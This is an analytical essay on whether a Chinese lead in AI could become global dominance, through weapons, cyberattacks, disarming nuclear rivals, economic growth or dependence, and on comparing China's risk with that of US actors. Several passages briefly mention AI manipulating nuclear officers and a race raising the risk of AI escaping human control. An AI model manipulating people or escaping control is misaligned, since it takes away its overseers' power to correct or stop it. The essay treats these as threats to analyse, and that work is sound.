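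## How could a Chinese lead become global and not only regional dominance?

If China used the world's best AI to win a war over Taiwan, it would be close to regional dominance. But the United States would still have its nuclear weapons, factories and AI companies, and India, Russia, Britain and France would still have their nuclear weapons. To dominate the world, China would need a way to make those countries obey, and there are five main candidates.

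With a narrow AI lead or even parity, China could use cyberattacks and foreign dependence on its technology to gain influence, but probably not control. Better weapons, an attack that disarmed other nuclear powers, or an economy larger than everyone else's might give it control, but only if AI provided a decisive advantage. The leads and times below are rough judgments, since nobody has a tested way to estimate them.

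| Route | Lead needed | Time needed | Would rivals notice? | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military superiority through research | About two years or more | Several years | Perhaps not the research, but probably the factories | Turning designs into working forces |
| Cyber access | A few months, or none | Days to months | Often only after an attack | Turning disruption into obedience |
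| Disarming nuclear rivals | Very large | Probably a decade or more | Probably | Destroying every submarine |
| Outgrowing the world | Enough to pass half of world output | About a decade | Yes | Keeping the technology from spreading |
| Dependence | None, if the products are cheap | Years | Yes | Keeping customers who can buy elsewhere |

### What nuclear weapons prevent

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would restrain even a country with superhuman AI. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before such weapons existed, it would have needed a powerful ally for that security.

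Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. Americans would care far more about keeping their own government than China would about replacing it, but China might care more about Taiwan than the United States does. An AI lead could therefore help China take Taiwan without giving it any power to rule the United States.

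### From a research lead to better weapons

In the first route, China would use its AI to speed up AI research, which would widen its lead until its AI could design much better weapons. Factories would build the weapons, soldiers would learn to use them, and rival armies would lose or surrender.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that advanced AI would probably produce a century of technological progress within a decade. At that pace, a two-year lag would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the weapons gap that Aschenbrenner describes in the Gulf War. A six-month lag would equal only five years.

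Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they argue that very advanced AI might be decisive against today's AI but not against AI only slightly behind it. They add that military strength may depend mainly on the number of weapons such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics could limit how fast AI can help produce them.

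A Chinese lead in AI is most likely to fall short of global dominance at the production stage. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. China's factories would help, but its army lacks experience.

Rivals might not notice the research lead in time. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Nothing similar would reveal that a Chinese data center had trained a superhuman model, though factories making millions of drones would be much harder to hide.

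Even an unbeatable conventional army would face nuclear weapons. Amodei worries that an attacker might attack anyway, because a government might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm. That worry is serious when the target is a remote island or an ally, but much less so when the drones are approaching the defender's capital.

### Breaking into other countries' systems

The second route is for China to use AI to find software flaws, break into foreign networks, stay hidden, and threaten to shut down power grids or payment systems. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model shows that the first step is realistic. Anthropic reported that, with the model's help, developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic also quoted a Chinese analyst who compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" facing a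 country that was still sharpening swords.

The Firefox case also shows that defenders can use the same ability to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Amodei argues, however, that this works only for defenders whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. If China led by a few months, its hackers would have that long to exploit flaws that nobody else could find. Some break-ins could last much longer, because many organizations are slow to update old equipment.

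The weakest step is turning disruption into obedience. A blackout could kill people and cause panic, but it would not let Beijing choose the next American president, and Washington could retaliate. An attack also reveals some of the attacker's methods, so defenders can start fixing the vulnerabilities it used. Fearon expects damage to military command systems to be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up quickly with physical force.

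Cyber access is therefore more dangerous as part of a war than as a separate route to power. Delays of a few weeks to American ships and aircraft, if China could cause them, might decide a battle over Taiwan. Fearon thinks that when both sides can break into each other's systems, neither can be sure its own operations will work, which may discourage war. Rendall and colleagues warn that such access could instead lead to war, because a country might not know that an enemy had already compromised its forces, and both sides could expect to win.

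### Disarming other nuclear powers

The third route would remove the main obstacle to conquest, nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack by protecting enough weapons to strike back, mostly on submarines that enemies cannot find. Amadori and colleagues note Aschenbrenner's claim that an AI leader's advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

Amodei is less certain. He suggests that AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. He accepts that none of this may be feasible but considers the stakes too high to rule it out.

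Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out what a successful first strike would require. The attacker has to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos at nearly the same time, and shoot down any missiles that survive. Pimpale believes cost is the main obstacle, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford:

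- radar satellites that look for the wakes of moving submarines
- laser satellites that can see as deep as 200 meters in clear weather
- underwater drones that follow any submarine the satellites find
- tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit

In his example of a successful defense, the interceptor costs $100,000, which is a hundred times cheaper than the hypothetical $10 million interceptor he starts with. A tenfold saving would only bring the cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile in his example.

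The technical evidence also suggests that missile submarines will remain hard to detect. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Cheaper satellites would not help if their sensors cannot reliably detect submarines. But if AI compressed decades of research into a few years, the threat could arrive much sooner than he expects.

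An attacker also has to find and destroy almost every nuclear weapon. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, each able to carry hundreds of warheads, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each, it rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives.

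Fearon adds that no country could test such an attack beforehand, so its leaders could not trust even a superhuman AI's estimate of success. Defenders could also make the attack harder by building decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks or hiding weapons inside the attacker's territory. The United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior. According to the Modern War Institute, underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature to mislead pursuers. An attack on warning satellites would alarm the victim and leave its submarines untouched. Fearon concedes that he has no good answer if AI could control the minds of nuclear officers, though nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems.

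*China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls China's buildup arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. It includes a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific, which *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes as a threat to American and allied submarines. Such a network could help China in a war over Taiwan. But American missile submarines also patrol the Atlantic, and global dominance would require China to disarm Russia, India, Britain and France too. An attack on any one of them would put the rest on alert.

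Preparations on this scale would take years, and rivals would probably see many of the satellites and interceptors. They could respond by building more missiles and submarines. Pimpale warns that a country with much better AI might add defenses more cheaply than its rivals could add weapons. He therefore thinks rivals would need to act while the gap was still small.

### Outgrowing everyone else

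China might not need to attack anyone if its economy became far larger than all the others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility, which it calls speculative. If AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, and growth may keep accelerating. The model it uses is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

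where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets the pace. An economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Suppose that one economy starts 1.5 times as large as another, and that they grow at first by 3 and 2 percent a year. After 20 years the larger one is 2.25 times the size of the other, and after 30 years it is six times the size.

Trade changes this result because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. A country could then outgrow the rest only if it, or a bloc it led, produced more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already do, but China would need its AI lead to reach that share.

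China would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology. Forethought considers the difficulty of doing this the strongest objection to the idea that one country's lead could become global, because companies want to sell their products abroad, and buyers can take them apart. For example, if the United States led and its AI directed factories in Germany, much of the new technology would end up outside the United States. China has more factories at home and more power to forbid exports, so it might keep more of the gains. According to a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, spying and copying happen at human speed, so they might not help much against a country advancing 100 times as fast as normal.

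*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves, and their number doubles about every two and a half years. China has 28 percent of world manufacturing. If all of it grew at that rate while everyone else's stood still, China's output would pass the rest of the world's combined in about three and a half years and be ten times as large in about 12. It would take longer in practice because China would start with few factories of this kind. According to the paper, authoritarian countries might also grow faster than democracies by saving more and ignoring environmental rules.

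Other governments would notice a boom like this and could restrict trade, share technology or form their own bloc. Those with nuclear weapons could still refuse Chinese demands. China might eventually use its wealth to build the defenses that Pimpale describes, but wealth alone would not make the United States obey.

### Making other countries dependent

In the fifth route, Beijing would sell AI so cheaply that other countries built their economies and police forces around it, then threaten to withdraw it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own frontier AI may permanently lose economic and political leverage. It focuses mainly on American suppliers, but a Chinese supplier could gain the same advantage.

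Beijing's leverage over a country depends on what the country buys. Downloaded open-weight models give Beijing little, but a tax office or hospital that relies on a Chinese-run data center is much more exposed, because the operator could cut off the service or might read the records. The most dependent customer may be a ruler whose police need Chinese engineers to keep their surveillance system running. That ruler could find it hard to refuse if Beijing asked for a vote at the United Nations, a naval base or the return of an exile.

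However, many customers can buy from someone else. If Beijing cut off one country, others would look for a second supplier. Washington gave them another reason to do so in June, when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. China's chip shortage also limits how many foreign customers its companies can serve. Over several years, this route could bring weak governments under strong Chinese influence, even if China doesn't lead in AI. But it gives Beijing little leverage over the United States, which has its own suppliers.

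Amodei raises the more extreme possibility that a state could use surveillance and propaganda to take over another country without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Fearon finds it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. The Chinese influence operations that OpenAI exposed mostly reached tiny audiences, which supports his view for now. But a personal assistant that people consulted every day could be far more persuasive than those operations.

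### Taiwan as a hinge

Taiwan matters to these routes both as territory and for its chip factories.

A fairly narrow lead might help China take Taiwan. Fearon thinks that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack, since US bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The advantage might not last, because the United States could spread out and hide its own missiles. Fearon also guesses that AI will favor defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves to take ground. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed.

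Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would not give China the lead in AI. They need foreign machines, materials and software, as well as Taiwanese engineers, who might refuse to work. The fighting could also wreck the factories. A war would more likely stop production for everyone. American companies would suffer most, because they buy far more of Taiwan's advanced chips than Chinese companies can.

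Even then, American companies would keep the chips they already had, so if they started with 11 times as much compute as Chinese companies, they would still have that lead the day after Taiwan's factories closed. The gap would narrow only as Chinese factories added chips faster than factories in South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. Taking Taiwan could improve China's position over several years, but China would still need one of the five routes to dominate the world.

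The factories could also give Beijing a reason to attack if it feared that the United States was about to build decisive AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

### Would rivals act first?

Countries that saw a decisive Chinese lead coming would have strong reasons to stop it. They could sabotage training runs, corrupt data, cut off supplies or bomb data centers. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage thinks the usual reasons to expect restraint are weaker than in the Cold War. The superpowers had years to develop hotlines, treaties and shared ideas about deterrence, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A leader who believed that a rival was about to neutralize the country's nuclear weapons might attack on incomplete information.

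There are practical obstacles to stopping a rival's AI development by force. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which an attack would become justified, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

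Much of this literature imagines China as the country falling behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the fear that a country with a decisive AI lead would destroy another's independence "trampling." IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. American leaders would probably have similar fears about a Chinese lead.

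Washington would have safer options than bombing, at least at first. Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips and chipmaking machines, so the United States and its allies could tighten their controls. Cyber sabotage could also delay a training run without killing anyone, though China might respond in kind. Both would work best before China could build its own chips and before its AI did most of the research. A slow or visible Chinese bid for dominance would therefore probably fail, but rivals might start a catastrophic war in stopping it.

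### A sphere in Asia or a world of blocs

A Chinese sphere of influence in Asia is much easier to imagine than global dominance. China would have to take Taiwan and drive American forces from nearby bases, which would require regional military superiority but not a decisive AI advantage. Even then, India and Russia could stay outside the sphere, and Japan and South Korea might build their own nuclear weapons once they no longer trusted American protection. Beijing would try to stop them, so the period before they had the weapons could be especially dangerous.

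The other possibility is a world of rival blocs, which Amodei fears and compares to the empires in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc would need to be ahead of the others. Each would use AI police and soldiers to control its own population, and nuclear weapons, or similarly powerful AI, would deter the others from conquering it or intervening against its rulers.

It's hard to say how long such regimes would last. Corruption, a fight over succession or a failure of the AI itself could still bring one down. But a bloc whose rulers commanded obedient machines would not depend on soldiers who could refuse orders, so its people would lose one of the ways in which dictatorships have ended. In August 1991, when hard-liners tried to seize power in Moscow, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

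## Does China still rank first when compared with other actors?

Global dominance would be hard for any actor to achieve, including China. China's rank depends on how likely each actor is to get decisive AI, how likely it would then be to use that AI to dominate others, and how bad the result would be.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Multiplying the three factors gives a rough score for each actor:

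risk = chance of getting decisive AI × chance of abuse × severity.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates for any real country or company. Actor A is unlikely to get decisive AI but would probably abuse it. Actor B is far ahead but would probably not abuse it.

| Invented case | Actor A | Actor B | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% × 80% × 1 = 0.08 | 80% × 10% × 1 = 0.08 | Tie |
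| A falls further behind | 5% × 80% × 1 = 0.04 | 85% × 10% × 1 = 0.085 | B |
| B's safeguards weaken | 10% × 80% × 1 = 0.08 | 80% × 20% × 1 = 0.16 | B |
| A's rule would be three times as bad | 10% × 80% × 3 = 0.24 | 80% × 10% × 1 = 0.08 | A |

For the next few years, China is less likely than the US to get decisive AI, because American companies have better models and far more compute. Anyone who ranks China first, as Amodei does, has to believe that its intentions outweigh that disadvantage. They can do so only up to a point. If the US government had a 10 percent chance of abusing decisive AI, China's chance could be at most ten times as high, since it can't exceed 100 percent. If China were also only one-twentieth as likely as the US to get decisive AI, it could rank first only if its dominance would be at least twice as bad.

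The chance of abuse is especially hard to estimate, for any government, because nobody has had decisive AI.

### Why some people put Americans first

Some people consider the US government or the leading AI companies a greater risk because they are ahead. The usual reply is that elections, courts and a free press still constrain them. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for reasons to prefer an American system. Erich Grunewald answered that American institutions might stop someone from using early AGI to concentrate power. He also thought that, because the Party controls the media, the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China.

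Another reader objected that whoever controlled superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would undermine those checks. The checks are therefore most useful before anyone has decisive AI, and they need time to work. They also protect Americans better than foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, and the comparison here is about dominance over other countries. The checks are a good reason to consider abuse by the United States less likely than abuse by China, but not to put its probability close to zero.

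### How bad would a future run by the Party be?

OscarD (2025) tried to answer this in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. OscarD mostly judges a future by the welfare of everyone in it, including perhaps trillions of people and digital minds who don't exist yet.

By that standard, OscarD tentatively expects the average person under Party rule to live fairly well. A Party that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from protest, so it might police speech less than it does now. It could use small drones to stop violent rebels without monitoring everyone's opinions. Superintelligence might also make central planning work about as well as markets, or at least prevent disasters like the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions.

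OscarD's main worry is that moral progress would probably slow down if a few leaders held all the power, because it needs open debate. Over recent centuries, this progress has included taking the interests of peasants, women, minorities and animals more seriously. In a civilization that spread through space, the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous. OscarD blames the system of government, not Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become a liberal democracy.

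Critics of the Party can reasonably call this too generous. OscarD concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control once secure, and that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake would judge such a future much more harshly. The essay also gives little weight to the persecution of minorities, partly because the Party might have forcibly assimilated them by then. By that reasoning, persecution counts for less if it succeeds. A ruler with nothing to fear from the public also has less reason to keep people healthy, prosperous or even alive.

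Other readers thought the essay too generous to the West. One doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI, wherever the AI was built, and expected some groups with vast computing power to break away and live under their own rules. Another leaned slightly toward a future under the Party, despite a family history with it, but considered both possibilities "incredibly risky". In the LessWrong discussion, someone argued that the Party would share the wealth from AI more equally than American billionaires would. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi does seem to care about reducing inequality, but that the treatment of Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong is a bad sign in anyone who might run the world.

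*Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a post about existential risk, separates two fears that people often combine: that Chinese control would make the distant future less valuable, and that a Chinese win would make AI more likely to escape human control. The post expresses doubt that the United States is more likely than China to shut down a profitable but dangerous project. But OscarD thinks a Chinese lead would increase the danger, because fewer people in China work on the problem and the lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would rush. OscarD expects that a single state-run project might reduce racing among Chinese companies, but only slightly.

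Severity can dominate the comparison because, unlike probability, it has no upper limit. Someone who thinks Party rule would destroy most of the value of the distant future can rank China first even if its chance of getting decisive AI is tiny. Someone who gives more weight to the next few decades will probably see a smaller difference in severity between actors, and will care more about who is ahead in AI.

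### What acting on the claim could cost

Even if China ranks first, trying to beat it could increase the total risk. Suppose that American policy reduced actor A's chance of getting decisive AI from 10 to 5 percent and that actor B gained those 5 points. If abuse by either actor would be equally severe, their combined risk would fall from 0.16 to 0.125. But if the race also weakened B's safeguards and raised its chance of abuse from 10 to 15 percent, the combined risk would be about 0.168, slightly above the original 0.16. This calculation leaves out accidents, which may be the largest harm.

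Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would take time, money and people away from alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They quote a warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. A race would also encourage secrecy, so the public would know less about the risks governments and companies were taking.

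Theory and experiments give this some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to take more risks in a game where pairs of people chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. Governments have advisers, rules and far more to lose than these players, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how Washington or Beijing would act.

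The race with China is also a convenient argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban, but it never became law. Abiri argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules seriously slow innovation, and moving faster makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. His evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Such percentages can exaggerate how close the models are, but even a six-month lead is short compared with a ten-year ban. If leads in AI disappear that quickly, a Chinese lead might be just as brief, which would give America less reason to fear losing the race.

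In late September 2026, Donald Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to launch a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders of six large companies signed it, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

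The United States might also create the competitor it fears. Beijing has not clearly joined an AI race, but Chinese leaders could respond to American talk of winning one, or to chip controls, with a crash program.

### Has rivalry prevented agreement?

So far the two governments have competed and negotiated at the same time. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks excluded chip export controls. Less than a week later, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) described as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By November they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China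 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington announced its limits on rented compute. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Tough controls evidently don't rule out every agreement, but this one is modest. Bessent described it as covering "major" military actions, and either country would find it very hard to check who had approved the other's strikes.

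A limit on training powerful models would need much better verification. Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder, especially if monitoring built into chips proves useful for enforcing an agreement. If China learned to do without American chips, any monitoring built into those chips would not cover it.

### Would a larger American lead make AI safer?

Supporters of a race reply that a secure lead gives the United States time and bargaining power. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use part of its lead for safety work if necessary. He also proposed a bargain, which Amadori and colleagues quote. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

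The Party would have reason to doubt that promise. Amodei once said he hoped democracies could use superior AI to secure an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of their position at the end of the Cold War. Chinese leaders remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power. A deal would be more believable if Washington offered it before winning, while China could still retaliate against a breach.

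Rendall and colleagues identify several other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan assumes that China would not start a war to stop the United States from getting superintelligence first. It also assumes that Washington would prioritize safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

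Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race always makes it more dangerous at low levels of capability but can make it safer at higher ones. That result is about the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it supports his doubt only indirectly.

A lead over China also gives a single company less time to pause than it seems to. Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its closest American competitor. If it paused alone for more than a month, it would fall behind that competitor. American companies could use the full six months only if they all slowed down together, which would probably require a law or a binding agreement. Anthropic's training delay shows that a company may give up some time voluntarily, but the delay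 doesn't bind other companies.

A larger lead therefore allows Americans to be careful but doesn't require it, and it might tempt China to take more risks to catch up. On balance, a larger lead probably helps if the leader is most likely to build the first truly dangerous system and has committed in advance to slowing down. Without that commitment, it may only mean that Americans build such a system sooner.

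### Who benefits from the claim?

People who warn about China often gain from the policies they recommend. AI companies have cited China to seek contracts and lighter regulation, and limits on Chinese developers also help them keep customers. In a 2025 submission on US policy, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Politicians gain a simple story and a popular target. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information, and stood to gain, exaggerated foreign threats.

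These interests can also affect who speaks up. Ding was surprised that Anthropic's *2028* paper provoked so little debate and noted that many of the people best qualified to criticize it work for Anthropic or hope to. They include several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy.

Skeptics can have interests too. Nvidia would earn more if Washington let it sell better chips to China, and Abiri teaches at a Chinese university. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, and whether Anthropic's argument about China is sound doesn't depend on whether the company has something to sell.

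A speaker's interest matters when a claim depends on trusting the speaker. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts used for distillation because they can't easily check it. They can check government evaluators' tests of Chinese models, or the leaked police records from Xinjiang, without trusting any AI company. Statements that go against a speaker's interest also deserve extra weight. For example, Amodei's list of dangerous actors includes AI companies like his own, which is awkward for a chief executive to tell customers and regulators.
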